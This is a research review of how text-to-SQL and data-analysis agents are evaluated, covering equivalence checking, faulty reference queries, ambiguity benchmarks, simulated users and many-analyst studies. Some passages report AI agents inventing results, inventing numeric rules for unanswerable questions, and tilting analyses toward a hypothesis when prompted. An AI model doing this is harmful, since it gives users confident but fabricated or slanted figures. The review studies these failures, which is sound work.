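*SpotIt* replaces luck with a search. No program can decide in general whether two SQL queries agree on every possible database, so the tool checks only databases with at most $K$ rows per table. In the formula below, $D$ ranges over all databases that fit the schema $S$, and $|R|$ is the number of rows in a table $R$:

$$Q_1 \simeq_{S,K} Q_2 \;\triangleq\; \forall D \in \mathrm{Instances}(S).\ \big(\forall R \in \mathrm{Relations}(D).\ |R| \le K\big) \Rightarrow Q_1(D) = Q_2(D).$$

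The tool represents the contents of each row by unknowns, so it doesn't have to try these databases one by one. It writes down what each query would return in terms of the unknowns and adds the condition that the two results differ. It then gives these conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose one query selects rows with `id > 1` and another selects rows with `id > 2`. With one row allowed, the solver finds that `id = 2` satisfies every condition, and that row is the counterexample. For the query that sums all of March's orders and the one that sums only the completed ones, a table with a single pending March order is enough. The tool then runs both queries on the counterexample in a real database engine to confirm that the results differ.

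A confirmed counterexample proves that two queries differ. If the solver shows that none exists, the queries agree on all databases up to the size limit, which was five rows per table in the experiments. They may still differ on larger databases. For example, a query for the five largest orders and one for the six largest agree on any table of five rows. In practice the limit seems to matter little, because going beyond three rows found few further differences.

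The tool could handle between 93.6% and 97.1% of the query pairs that had passed BIRD's test, depending on the system. Coverage was much lower on 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0, at 60.9% for the model OmniSQL and 50.9% for GPT-5. Over half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which compute values such as ranks or running totals across rows. A pair that the tool cannot handle still counts as correct, so the revised scores are still too high by the tool's own standard.

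On 1,533 BIRD questions, the search cut the scores of ten leading systems by 10 to 14 points. The top system, CSC-32B, fell to fourth place. Its score dropped from 71.32% to 57.82%, which means 207 of its passing queries were not equivalent to the reference. On Spider 2.0, OmniSQL's score fell from 34.1% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 42.2% to 36.3%.

Not all of those losses were the systems' errors. The researchers inspected a random sample of 50 queries by CSC-32B for which the tool had found a counterexample. The system was at fault in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the other 64%. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries were the system's mistakes and about 21 reflected a different reading of the question. On another 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test with queries that differed from the reference, and the reference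 was faulty in 31 of them. Execution accuracy had therefore missed annotators' mistakes as well as the systems'.

The solver may choose unrealistic databases. A company learns little about its own data from a counterexample that needs a missing value in a column that is always full, or a district with a nonsense name. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) addressed this with *SpotIt+*, which infers plausible limits from the benchmark's database and allows only counterexamples that stay within them. The limits include the range of a numeric column, the fixed list of values a column can take, and whether values can be missing. Because a small database can suggest false limits, a language model reviews them, and it kept 1,916 of the 6,264 candidates.

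One BIRD question, about districts where average income exceeds 8,000, shows why the review matters. The reference query also includes districts at exactly 8,000. The lowest income in BIRD's database is 8,110, so the mistake doesn't affect the result there. If the tool had treated 8,110 as the lowest possible income, it could not have exposed the mistake. The reviewing model loosened that limit, and the tool found a counterexample with an income of exactly 8,000.

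The ten systems' scores fell by 6 to 9 points with realistic limits, compared with 9 to 12 without them in the same experiment. *SynSQL* found a similar drop using a different method. So on BIRD, between one in twelve and one in seven of the passing queries probably differ from the reference in a way that realistic data could reveal. That estimate depends on what counts as realistic, which the researchers say is ultimately for the user to decide.

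### Asking a language model to compare

A language model can also judge whether the two queries mean the same thing. It can do this even for queries that a solver cannot encode, but its judgment is not proof.

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested such judges on SQL in which a language model evaluates some of the conditions, such as whether a review sounds angry. It measured how often each method agreed with the researchers' manual checks of the queries. On Google's BigQuery, execution accuracy agreed only 52.8% of the time, and most of the disagreements were correct queries that it rejected. A judge that had to invent small databases to tell the queries apart agreed 77.8% of the time, and one that had to explain and compare the queries agreed 80.6% of the time. On another platform, the three figures were 26.7%, 73.3% and 86.7%.

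Showing the inventing judge the real results lowered its accuracy on BigQuery from 77.8% to 66.7%, because real results that agreed clashed with the instruction to look for a counterexample. The percentages correspond to only about 36 queries on one platform and 15 on the other. The ranking of the methods may also not carry over to ordinary SQL, where results do not vary with a model's judgement.

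Models can also review the reference queries, and the evidence for this use is better. In the audits by Jin and Zhu, experts confirmed 83% of the faults that a model-based reviewer reported in BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. The reviewer also found 85.7% of the faults in BIRD Mini-Dev that other experts had already listed. Zhu and Choi used it on BIRD's training questions, where experts checked every question over several rounds. The experts confirmed 90.6% of its reports, but it had found only 24.5% of the faults. The earlier list for BIRD Mini-Dev probably contained the more obvious faults, so 24.5% is the better guide to how many the reviewer finds. The faults it reports are therefore worth checking, but its approval is very weak evidence that a query is correct.

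### A model trained on corrected questions

Faulty references affect training as well as scores, because reinforcement learning usually rewards a match with the reference. Zhu and Choi applied a formal equivalence checker during such training and found that, on average, 32.8% of the rewarded matches were false, meaning the model's query was not equivalent to the reference. The share did not fall as training went on.

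The researchers corrected 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, with two to four rounds of expert work on each, and found faults in 61% of them. They also changed the reward so that a query whose answer matched the reference earned 0.8 instead of 1 if the equivalence checker showed that the two queries were not equivalent. The model lost 0.1 for each rule it broke about using the supplied background knowledge. They used the corrected questions and the new reward to train Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, and tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. The first has corrected questions, notes and reference queries, while the second corrects only the reference queries and leaves the questions as unclear as before.

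The model scored 93.8% on the fully corrected version. On the version with the original questions, it scored 91.4% with one attempt per question and 93.0% when the researchers sampled 16 queries and took the most common result. The human score is 92.96%, so the researchers describe this as the first system to reach human level. The comparison is loose because the people answered different questions, from BIRD's hidden and uncorrected test set. The effect of the training data is clearer. Training the same model with the same method on BIRD's original questions lowered its score by 5 to 7 points compared with no training, because it learned the annotators' mistakes. Training it on the corrected questions raised its score by about as much.

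Taking the most common of 16 results is a sensible way to guess an annotator's reading if the annotator chose the popular one. But it changes nothing for the bookkeeper, because the vote gives 90 whenever most of the sampled queries sum completed orders by order date.

The researchers then examined what was left. Across the two versions they collected 64 wrong answers, which came from 43 different questions because some appeared in both. They put 20 down to defects in the model's SQL, most often a missing filter that the database required. They attributed the other 44 to questions that allowed the model's reading as well as the annotator's:

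| Source of the disagreement | Cases | Example | Reference query | Model's query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which column, table or value | 9 | "Fresno schools" | Schools in the county | Schools in the city |
| Form of the output | 20 | "List the recorded lap time" | Milliseconds | Readable time |
| Which items to include | 15 | "Single-bonded molecules" | At least one single bond | Only single bonds |

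Some of these disagreements would harm a user more than others. Someone who expects a time and gets milliseconds will usually notice, but someone who asks about Fresno's schools and gets an average for the county has no such clue. The 24 cases about columns and scope are mostly of this second kind. The group on output form also includes a case that could mislead a user. For a question about posts tagged "humor", the reference query accepts only posts with that single tag, while the model's query also accepts posts that have other tags as well.

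Two of the authors sorted the cases, and they had a reason to classify them as ambiguity rather than as defects in their own model. Some of the cases are debatable, but the examples they print are convincing. Of the 44 cases, 20 come from the version whose questions experts had already rewritten to be clear, so careful editing evidently leaves some questions with a second reading.

### One reference per question

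The 44 cases were found only because the model disagreed with the reference. Nobody sorted the more than 900 answers that matched. Some of those questions surely also had two readings, and the model and the annotator happened to choose the same one. The PlanPool paper would call these matches ungrounded successes, and a higher score can include more of them.

More rigorous grading does not help with this. Suppose the reference query again sums completed orders by order date, the amount of order 103 is missing from the test database, and the person asking is the bookkeeper, who wants 70:

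| Generated query | Result | Execution accuracy | Many databases or formal search | For the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, by order date | 90 | Pass | Fail | Wrong |
| Completed orders, by order date | 90 | Pass | Pass | Wrong |
| Completed orders, by payment date | 70 | Fail | Fail | Right |

The better methods correct the verdict on the query for all orders, but they give the same verdicts as execution accuracy on the other two. A solver can prove that the query for completed orders by order date agrees with the reference on every small database, yet the bookkeeper still gets the wrong figure. A language-model judge that compares the two queries has the same limitation. All these methods compare the generated query with a single intended query, so they can't show whether the question determined that intended query.

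Benchmark builders have allowed more than one answer in a few narrow cases. Since July 2023, BIRD has accepted both queries that return one of several tied rows and queries that return them all. Zhu and Choi changed the grading of requests for "any two papers" by an author, so that any two correct papers count. Each of these rules covers one particular kind of choice. A question about March revenue can have several readings, depending on which date defines the month, and it would need its own list of acceptable ones.

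*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that the questions users type into a live system, unlike benchmark questions, have no reference SQL, so a company cannot compute execution accuracy on them without paying people to write the queries. Those people would have to decide what each user meant.

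## Benchmarks whose questions have several readings

Grading against one reference query per question shows only whether a system chose the annotator's reading. Several teams have therefore built benchmarks that list two or more correct queries per question. Depending on the benchmark, a system earns credit for writing every correct query, labelling the question as ambiguous, or finding out through dialogue which reading the user intends.

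These scores can conflict for the same behaviour. Suppose the answer key for the March question contains the queries that return 140, 90 and 70, and the user in the dialogue is the bookkeeper, who wants 70.

| What the system does | Every reading | Label | The user's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 90 | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| Returns 70 without asking | No credit | No credit | Credit |
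| Says the question is ambiguous, then returns 90 | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Lists 140, 90, 70 and a faulty 150 without comment | Credit | No credit | No credit |
| Asks which orders and which date, then returns 70 | No credit | Credit | Credit |

The bookkeeper can rely only on the system that asks which reading is meant. But that system scores zero for "every reading" because it wrote a single query, and it gets the same score for the user's reading as the system that guessed 70.

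### Listing every reading: AmbiQT and AMBROSIA

*Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* introduced AmbiQT, which has just over 3,000 questions with two correct queries each. It keeps Spider's questions but changes the databases, adding near-synonymous columns and tables as well as tables of precomputed figures. With the precomputed figures, a "total" might be a stored value or a sum that the query has to calculate. A system earns credit if its five most probable queries include both correct ones.

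Systems in 2023 rarely produced queries covering the different readings of a question. For example, one question asks for the names of high school students and how many friends each has, on a database with the columns `full_name` and `given_name`. Three of a model's five attempts used `given_name`, the other two used columns that did not exist, and none used `full_name`. Beam search, the usual method for getting several outputs from a model, keeps the most probable strings, which tend to be small edits of the best one, so all five attempts can express the same reading.

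The AMBROSIA benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three readings. Saparina and Lapata had a language model generate its 846 small databases and hired people who knew SQL to write the questions. The best model tested in 2024, Llama 3 70B, wrote 31% of the correct queries for the ambiguous questions, compared with about 65% when each reading had its own clear question. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

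Newer systems do far better, but how much better depends on how the grader treats surplus answers. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested IntentRL, a model trained on AMBROSIA's training questions with reinforcement learning. On 440 test questions, 131 of them ambiguous, it covered every reading 82.3% of the time. But it writes five queries for every question, and on 76.4% of the questions it produced more distinct results than there were readings. Users would have to reject the surplus results themselves. When the researchers gave credit only for exactly the right set of answers, IntentRL scored 20.2% and their own system, AIR, scored 49.1%.

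Strict matching can also reject a reasonable query. One question asks for venues that can "accommodate 500 people". Most people would include larger venues, as AIR's query did, but the query earned no credit because the answer key requires a size of exactly 500.

A benchmark with few kinds of ambiguity is also easy to prepare for. When Hu and colleagues gave the model o4-mini a description of AMBROSIA's three kinds, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 52% to 80%. On their own benchmark, ARCS, whose ambiguities come from real, unaltered databases, a description of ARCS's kinds of ambiguity raised the model's accuracy only from 42% to 46%. Part of a high score on AMBROSIA may therefore come from knowing which ambiguities to look for, and a system will not have that information in ordinary use.

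### Labels and scripted dialogues: PRACTIQ

For *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024) adapted Spider into about 2,800 dialogues that cover four kinds of ambiguous and four kinds of unanswerable question. They made "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" ambiguous by replacing the capacity column with two columns, one for seated and one for standing spectators. They made some other questions unanswerable by deleting from the database the value that the question mentions.

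Each dialogue has four turns: the user's question, the assistant's clarifying question, the user's reply, and the final query with an explanation of its result. The team first built the final query by using a program to edit the original Spider query, then had a language model write a user reply to match it. This avoids many mistakes in the reference queries. A system under test has to name the category of the opening question and write the final query.

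The script gives every system the same clarifying question and the same reply between those two steps, even if the system would have asked about something else or not asked at all. The SQL score therefore measures whether a system can use a clarification, but the bookkeeper's problem in March is that the system never asks for one.

The label score also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions. In the balanced test sets of ABISS, the benchmark by Sullutrone and colleagues, 53.8% of the questions are ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would get that score. On the BIRD part, the smallest model they tested scored 51.6%. A model's label can also differ from what it does. Their models labelled 85% to 89% of the unanswerable questions correctly, but when they could respond freely, they began by explaining the problem on only 70% of those questions.

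### BIRD-Interact: a conversation with a budget

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the script with a live conversation. It has 900 tasks, 600 in the full set and 300 in a lighter set with simpler databases. Twelve annotators took clear tasks from an earlier benchmark, LiveSQLBench, and made them unclear, mainly by using vague wording, such as "elderly people" with no age given, or by removing entries from the knowledge base that comes with each database. In one task, the knowledge base explains "urgent care" through a score called AVS, and AVS through two other quantities. Once the annotators hide the AVS entry, the system has to ask what AVS means. Missing values already in the data add further uncertainty.

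Tasks in the full set have 3.9 ambiguities on average. The annotators linked each one they introduced to the fragment of the correct query that resolves it. They also checked that the clarifications were necessary and sufficient to solve the task. Each task has a follow-up request that builds on the first. A system that fails the first request never receives the follow-up. About a third of the tasks change the database instead of only reading from it, so the grader runs test cases on the outcome.

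The researchers limit how much help a system can get, since real users lose patience. In the fixed dialogue, the number of clarifying questions it may ask is

$$\tau = m + \lambda,$$

where $m$ is the number of annotated ambiguities and $\lambda$ is the user's patience, normally 3. In the agent setting, the system chooses its own steps, such as reading the schema, looking up knowledge, running a query or asking the user. Each step uses up part of a budget of

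$$B = 6 + 2m + 2\lambda.$$

For a task with four ambiguities, the system gets seven questions in the dialogue or 20 points as an agent, and it can see how many it has left.

#### A simulated user that does not give the answer away

Thousands of such conversations are too many to hold by hand, so a program plays the user. This *simulated user* is usually a language model that is given the hidden intention and answers the system's questions. A language model used on its own does this badly because it tends to reveal too much. When Hu and colleagues put every intended reading into the simulated user's instructions, the model often resolved ambiguities that the system had not asked about.

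In Huo and colleagues' method, a model first sorts the system's question into one of three groups: questions about an annotated ambiguity, questions about some other reasonable detail of the query, and improper questions. Then a model writes a reply suited to that group. In the March example, "Which date decides the month?" concerns an annotated ambiguity and gets the answer "the payment date". "How should I round the figure?" concerns another detail, and the reply comes from the matching part of the reference query. "What is the correct SQL?" is improper and gets a refusal.

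A test of the design used 2,100 questions that experts had sorted by hand. Ordinary simulated users gave unsuitable replies to improper questions up to 67.4% of the time, depending on the underlying model. The two-stage version reduced this to as little as 2.7%.

Experts also played the user, with seven systems on 100 tasks. The researchers compared how often each system succeeded with the experts and with a simulated user. The correlation was 0.84 for a two-stage simulated user based on GPT-4o and 0.61 for plain GPT-4o. With only seven systems, the difference could be due to chance. Even a high correlation shows only that systems rank in much the same order with the simulated user as with people. Every system could still do better, or worse, with real users.

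#### What the 2025 results say

GPT-5, the newest model in the original test, completed both requests in 8.67% of the full set's tasks when the dialogue was fixed and in 17.00% when it acted as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the fixed dialogue, 16.33%. These scores date from 2025, and newer versions of the models have since come out.

The scores are low partly because each task contains several ambiguities. A system with an 80% chance of handling each one correctly would handle all four in a task only 41% of the time, even before any errors in its SQL. Some of the ambiguities are also minor. The annotators included unstated decimal precision, for example, which Hu and colleagues treat as a convention rather than an ambiguity. A failed task in BIRD-Interact may therefore reflect a serious misreading or just the wrong number of decimals.

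Business questions were harder than requests to change data. As an agent, GPT-5 completed 11% of the business tasks and 30% of the data-management tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to business logic, which varies between companies, while changes to a database follow standard patterns.

GPT-5 had the lowest success rate of the seven models on the first request in the fixed dialogue (14.50%) but the highest as an agent (29.17%). To find out whether its low score came from writing SQL or from asking clarifying questions, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification dialogues that two higher-scoring models, Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini, had held with the simulated user, so that GPT-5 only had to write the query. Its success rate rose markedly with either model's dialogues, so it could write more of the queries correctly once it had the right information.

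The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5 asked poor questions, but later results on ARCS suggest a possible reason. GPT-5 found every annotated ambiguity in 59% of the ARCS tasks, a far higher share than other companies' models, but its list never exactly matched the annotated one. A model that flags too many ambiguities could easily use a limited number of questions on the wrong ones.

BIRD-Interact's success rates do not separate grounded from ungrounded successes. The PlanPool researchers later applied that distinction to its tasks.

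### ABISS: two users with the same question

Sullutrone and colleagues expose guesses in another way with ABISS, in which two simulated users type the same ambiguous question but want different things. For example, one might want March revenue by order date, which is 90, and the other by payment date, which is 70. A system that always returns 90 satisfies only the first user. Unless a single answer serves both users, a system that never asks what they mean cannot score above 50% on ambiguous questions.

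Three large open models wrote the questions for 22 databases from BIRD and Spider, and ten automatic checks removed nearly two thirds of the candidates. An ambiguous question was kept only if its two readings returned different results and a model that had not written it produced the right result when given the intended reading. The remaining 5,855 questions include answerable and unanswerable ones, with each reading of an ambiguous question counted separately.

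The simulated user is again a two-stage program. First, three models vote on whether the system's question concerns the actual ambiguity, a side issue or something irrelevant. Then one of them writes the reply. Irrelevant questions get a fixed refusal. A system may ask up to three questions before it has to write a query or explain why it cannot.

The researchers tested nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The average accuracy on ambiguous questions depended heavily on what the systems knew and whether they could ask:

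| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| No asking, correct category supplied | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Dialogue, system's own guess at the category supplied | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, correct category supplied | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Intended meaning stated in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The 20.3% does not measure how often guesses succeed, because systems in that condition could decline to answer. They knew the question was ambiguous but could not ask about it, and the four largest open models wrote no query for nearly 60% of the ambiguous questions. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison. When a system asked a relevant question and got a reply, its accuracy came within three points of its accuracy with the meaning stated in advance. Most of the remaining gap came from conversations in which it never asked.

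Asking for clarification could even matter more than skill at SQL. When the meaning was stated in advance, Qwen3.8-Flash scored below GPT-OSS and Nemotron. In dialogue, it scored above both because it asked for clarification on 96% of the ambiguous questions.

#### Failing to notice the ambiguity

In practice no one tells a system that a question is ambiguous, and the models labelled about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When they did recognise a question as ambiguous, they nearly always named the right kind of ambiguity. They usually noticed vague words and conflicting definitions, but they recognised grammatical ambiguity, as in "List the professors and students in engineering", in a quarter of the conversations or fewer.

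A wrong label then discouraged the models from asking for clarification. On ambiguous questions they had labelled answerable, models asked in 15% of conversations when the prompt repeated their own label and in 80% when it gave the correct one. Models that classified better also tended to ask less after their own wrong label. The two best classifiers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, asked in only 3.0% and 0.8% of these conversations, compared with 59.6% and 89.5% when given the correct label. A developer who adds a separate ambiguity detector should therefore expect its misses to suppress questions that the model might otherwise have asked.

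Systems failed in a related way on unanswerable questions, some of which need a rule that the database does not contain, such as what earns a user a "gold badge". When systems wrote queries for these questions anyway, 64% of the queries used a number found in neither the question nor the supplied knowledge, such as a reputation of at least 1,000. Of all the queries, 78% returned rows, so the user would have seen a plausible answer based on an invented rule.

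#### What the pairs reveal about luck

Each ambiguous question has two users, so the researchers could count how often a system gave both of them what they wanted. For questions like "What activities does each gym offer?", where the scope of "each" is unclear, average accuracy was 47.7% when systems worked from their own labels, but they gave both users the right answer in only 10.5% of the pairs. The share would be around 23% if success with one user were independent of success with the other. It was lower because the answer that was right for one user was often wrong for the other.

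Some answers covered both readings without a clarifying question. If a database has a personal and an institutional email address for each student, a query can return both columns. The grader accepts extra columns, so the query passes whichever address the user wanted. Among questions where two columns have similar names, 29.9% of the correct answers were of this kind. If they counted as wrong, Qwen3.5 would fall from second to eighth place on these questions. Hu and colleagues deliberately give such answers full credit, and Dong and colleagues wrote some into PRACTIQ as helpful responses. That seems right when the columns have clear names, because the user can see both values and choose. Covering both readings is harder when they call for different rows.

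### Models tend to choose the same reading

When models answered without asking for clarification, they usually favoured the same one of the two readings. Sullutrone and colleagues counted a model as leaning towards a reading if, without clarification, it gave at least three answers that fitted either reading and most of those fitted the same one. At least five of the ten models leaned one way or the other on 259 questions. On these questions, an average of 94.0% of the leaning models favoured the same reading. Random choices would have given 64.0% rather than 50%, because the measure counts the larger group on each question.

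Saparina and Lapata had found a similar bias in a single model. When Llama 3 70B answered AMBROSIA's questions correctly under at least one reading, it took "each gym" to mean every gym separately in more than 80% of cases. When a phrase could describe one noun or two, as in "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", it applied the phrase to both more than 97% of the time.

When models share a default, comparing their answers is a weaker safeguard against misreadings. If a manager doubts the figure of 90 and asks a second company's assistant the March question, it may well return 90 too. The two models could agree because 90 fits the usual meaning of revenue, or because both have learned the same habit. Their agreement is weak evidence of whether this manager wanted pending orders included.

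The models were also less likely to ask for clarification when they had a strong default reading. Where at least 90% of the answers they gave without asking followed one reading, they answered without asking in 51% of conversations, compared with 22% elsewhere. Users who mean something other than a strong default are therefore less likely to be asked which reading they meant.

How often this harms real users depends on how many of them mean the less common reading. ABISS cannot measure that because it gives both users equal weight. If nine out of ten people at a company mean completed orders when they say "revenue", a system that assumes so will be right far more often than it is on ABISS. In the Spider part, two experts checked a sample and found both readings natural for only 77.1% of the ambiguous questions. For some of the rest, the shared default may be common sense.

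### Are the questions and the users realistic?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that their ambiguity is artificial, created by language models or annotators, and that their simulated users are too helpful. If real questions are mostly clear, or real people give muddled answers, a company can learn little about its own system from the scores.

In audits of ABISS, two experts examined 130 questions and judged 95.0% of those they rated for realism to be plausible for the database. They agreed with the assigned category for 90.8% of the questions, but accepted only 83.1% of the reference queries overall and 73.8% in the BIRD part. Errors in the benchmark therefore probably explain some of the gap between 72.4% and a perfect score when the meaning was stated in advance. They matter less for the comparison between asking and not asking, because both were graded against the same reference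 queries.

The models that wrote the questions could also have had an advantage in answering them. To check, the researchers built a second set in which Qwen3.5 alone wrote the questions, checked them and played the user. With the correct category supplied, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose by 6.8 points, while GPT-OSS's fell by 1.6 and Nemotron's by 4.3. A further run showed that the gain came from the questions, not the simulated user. When three models wrote questions and checked each other's work, the researchers found no advantage for a model on its own questions.

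An expert can confirm that someone might ask about professors and students in engineering without knowing how often a question's grammar misleads a system at work. ARCS comes closer to real conditions because Hu and colleagues left its six databases unchanged. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers kept those that were realistic and truly ambiguous. The benchmark is small, with 101 questions and 311 tasks, but models still often missed the result the user intended. GPT-5 reached it in 57.88% of the tasks. The newer GPT-6 Sol reached it in only 51.77%, although it was better at writing SQL when the meaning was clear (74.60% against 67.52%). GPT-6 Sol found every annotated ambiguity in only 41% of the tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Manufactured ambiguity therefore doesn't explain the difficulty, which persisted in a model that wrote better SQL.

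The evidence on simulated users is more mixed. In ABISS, experts checked 220 turns and agreed with the simulated user's judgement of the system's question 94.6% of the time, after weighting the sample to represent all turns. None of the replies revealed SQL or details of the schema. Most of the mistakes made the simulated user less helpful than a patient person would have been, because it refused to answer a reasonable question. When it called a question irrelevant, it was right only 62.9% of the time.

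A simulated user is still easier to deal with than a real one. Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that theirs never gives a vague or mistaken clarification and never changes what it is asking for. The shop's sales manager, asked whether to include pending orders, might reply "just the normal revenue". The system would then have used one of its three questions and still have no basis for choosing between 140 and 90.

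## Data-analysis agents: many unstated choices in one answer

A BIRD-Interact task contains about four ambiguities, all affecting one or two queries. A *data-analysis agent* does a larger job. Asked "Did the spring promotion work?", it writes a program that loads, cleans and joins the tables, leaves out some rows, computes a statistic and draws a chart. It then adds a paragraph about the result, which may be all the user reads.

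An *analytic choice* is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options, where the question does not determine which to take. Researchers often call it a fork, after the "garden of forking paths" described by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. Some choices settle what the question means, such as which date to use when counting orders in March. Others concern method, such as whether to fit a trend to the raw figures or to their logarithms. Either can change the answer, though the asker may have a view only about the date.

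### Twelve analyses of four orders

Suppose the shop's sales manager asks an agent, "How big was a typical sale in March?" The agent has to choose between the order date and the payment date, and between all orders and completed ones. It also has to decide what a typical sale is. It could take the average order, the median order (the middle one by size), or the average per product sold. Two dates, two sets of orders and three measures make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 analyses:

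| Orders used | Average per order | Median order | Average per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by order date | 46.67 | 50 | 35 |
| Completed, by order date | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| All, by payment date | 35 | 35 | 23.33 |
| Completed, by payment date | 35 | 35 | 23.33 |

The twelve analyses give six different figures, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. The figure 35 is both the average order paid for in March and the average per product ordered in March, so two agents that both report 35 may have measured different things.

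If an analysis involves $k$ independent choices and choice $i$ has $n_i$ options, the number of possible analyses is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k.$$

Two more two-way choices, such as whether to include tax and whether to leave out unusually large orders, would raise the number of possible analyses for the shop from 12 to 48. Ten two-way choices give 1,024 analyses. The number of different results is usually smaller, because some choices don't affect the result on the data at hand. For example, the status filter changes nothing here once the agent uses payment dates.

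Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had an agent list the analysis options open to researchers in ten published studies, mostly in information systems and finance. It found 10 to 28 decisions and 138 to 266 options per study. A second agent judged whether each option was sound, and rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. The large number of questionable options shows that no sharp line separates a defensible analysis from a mistaken one.

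### Twenty-nine teams and one question

People disagree in the same way. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same data on soccer players and referees and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The analysts also reviewed one another's methods, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

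The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the factors an analysis holds constant. Most teams agreed on the direction, but someone who read only one report could have concluded that the odds were slightly lower for darker-skinned players or that they were nearly three times as high.

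A later project had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that the organisers' list of analytic choices explained only 2.6% of that variation. In finance, Gao and Xiao report that 164 teams tested six hypotheses on shared data, and the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. A result's margin of error covers only the uncertainty within its own analysis, so it can make the result look far more certain than it is.

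### Many AI analysts on one dataset

The soccer teams may have disagreed partly because they estimated different quantities. To rule that out, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told their agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025, two Claude and two Qwen, on three datasets, including the soccer data. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

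The analyses that passed still disagreed. One task used US election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. Valid analyses found both positive and negative effects, depending on choices such as the covariates, the regression method and how they combined election years. The quantity being estimated was fixed, so these differences came from the choice of method, which an asker is unlikely to think to specify.

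Gao and Xiao left more of the question unspecified. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and had them test six hypotheses. One concerned whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both are right, because the share price rose over the period.

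Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers about volume. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned less than 0.3. Adding "in dollars" or "in shares" to each answer would have removed nearly all of the apparent disagreement.

Agents can be just as unstable on business questions. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, on 50 questions from its own business areas, asking each question three times with each of two model configurations. The weaker configuration gave up early in 73% of runs. The stronger one never did, but on 41 of the 50 questions it changed the tables it used or its interpretation between runs, and it was fully stable on only one question. Some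 of these changes may have been harmless, since switching between equivalent tables also counted as a change. Still, an employee who asked the same question twice could get two different, coherent answers with no sign that the source had changed.

The wording of a request can also influence an analysis. Bertran and colleagues found that the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when agents were encouraged to search for supporting results than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor only partly closed this gap. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect.

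Evidence is mixed on whether giving agents a prior belief is enough to change their conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposite prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, in four fields. Alizadeh and colleagues reran the immigration study with 20 runs each of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When they told the agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy, the agents changed many of their methods, but their average estimates and conclusions did not change detectably. Telling the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis raised the number of runs in which Claude Code declared support from 2 to 18 out of 20, but raised Codex's only from 3 to 5. A manager's request to "show that the promotion worked" is closer to that instruction than to a neutral question.

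### What the benchmarks score

Relying on a single reference answer is even more of a problem in data-analysis benchmarks than in text-to-SQL benchmarks. Gomm and colleagues found that questions with only one reading were especially rare in DA-Code and DA-Eval, two collections of complex analysis tasks. Many of the questions specify the procedure but not exactly which data to apply it to. The benchmarks accept only one intended answer, so an agent can lose points for a reasonable analysis.

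*BLADE* (2024) was an early attempt to accept several justifiable analyses of the same question. Analysts worked on 12 real datasets, each with a research question, and then judged alternative decisions proposed by their peers and by language models. The answer key contains 536 decisions they considered justifiable. They also marked some as unjustifiable, to test whether agents can tell the difference. *DAComp* (2025) instead grades the agent's work with a detailed rubric that covers six qualities, including complete coverage of the question, clear writing and depth of analysis.

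Two other benchmarks test analysis through conversation. *ConDABench* (2025) gives agents vague questions and a simulated user who answers follow-up questions by consulting the code of the intended analysis. *IDA-Bench* (2025) builds conversations from real Python notebooks, so the simulated user reflects an actual analyst's subjective decisions.

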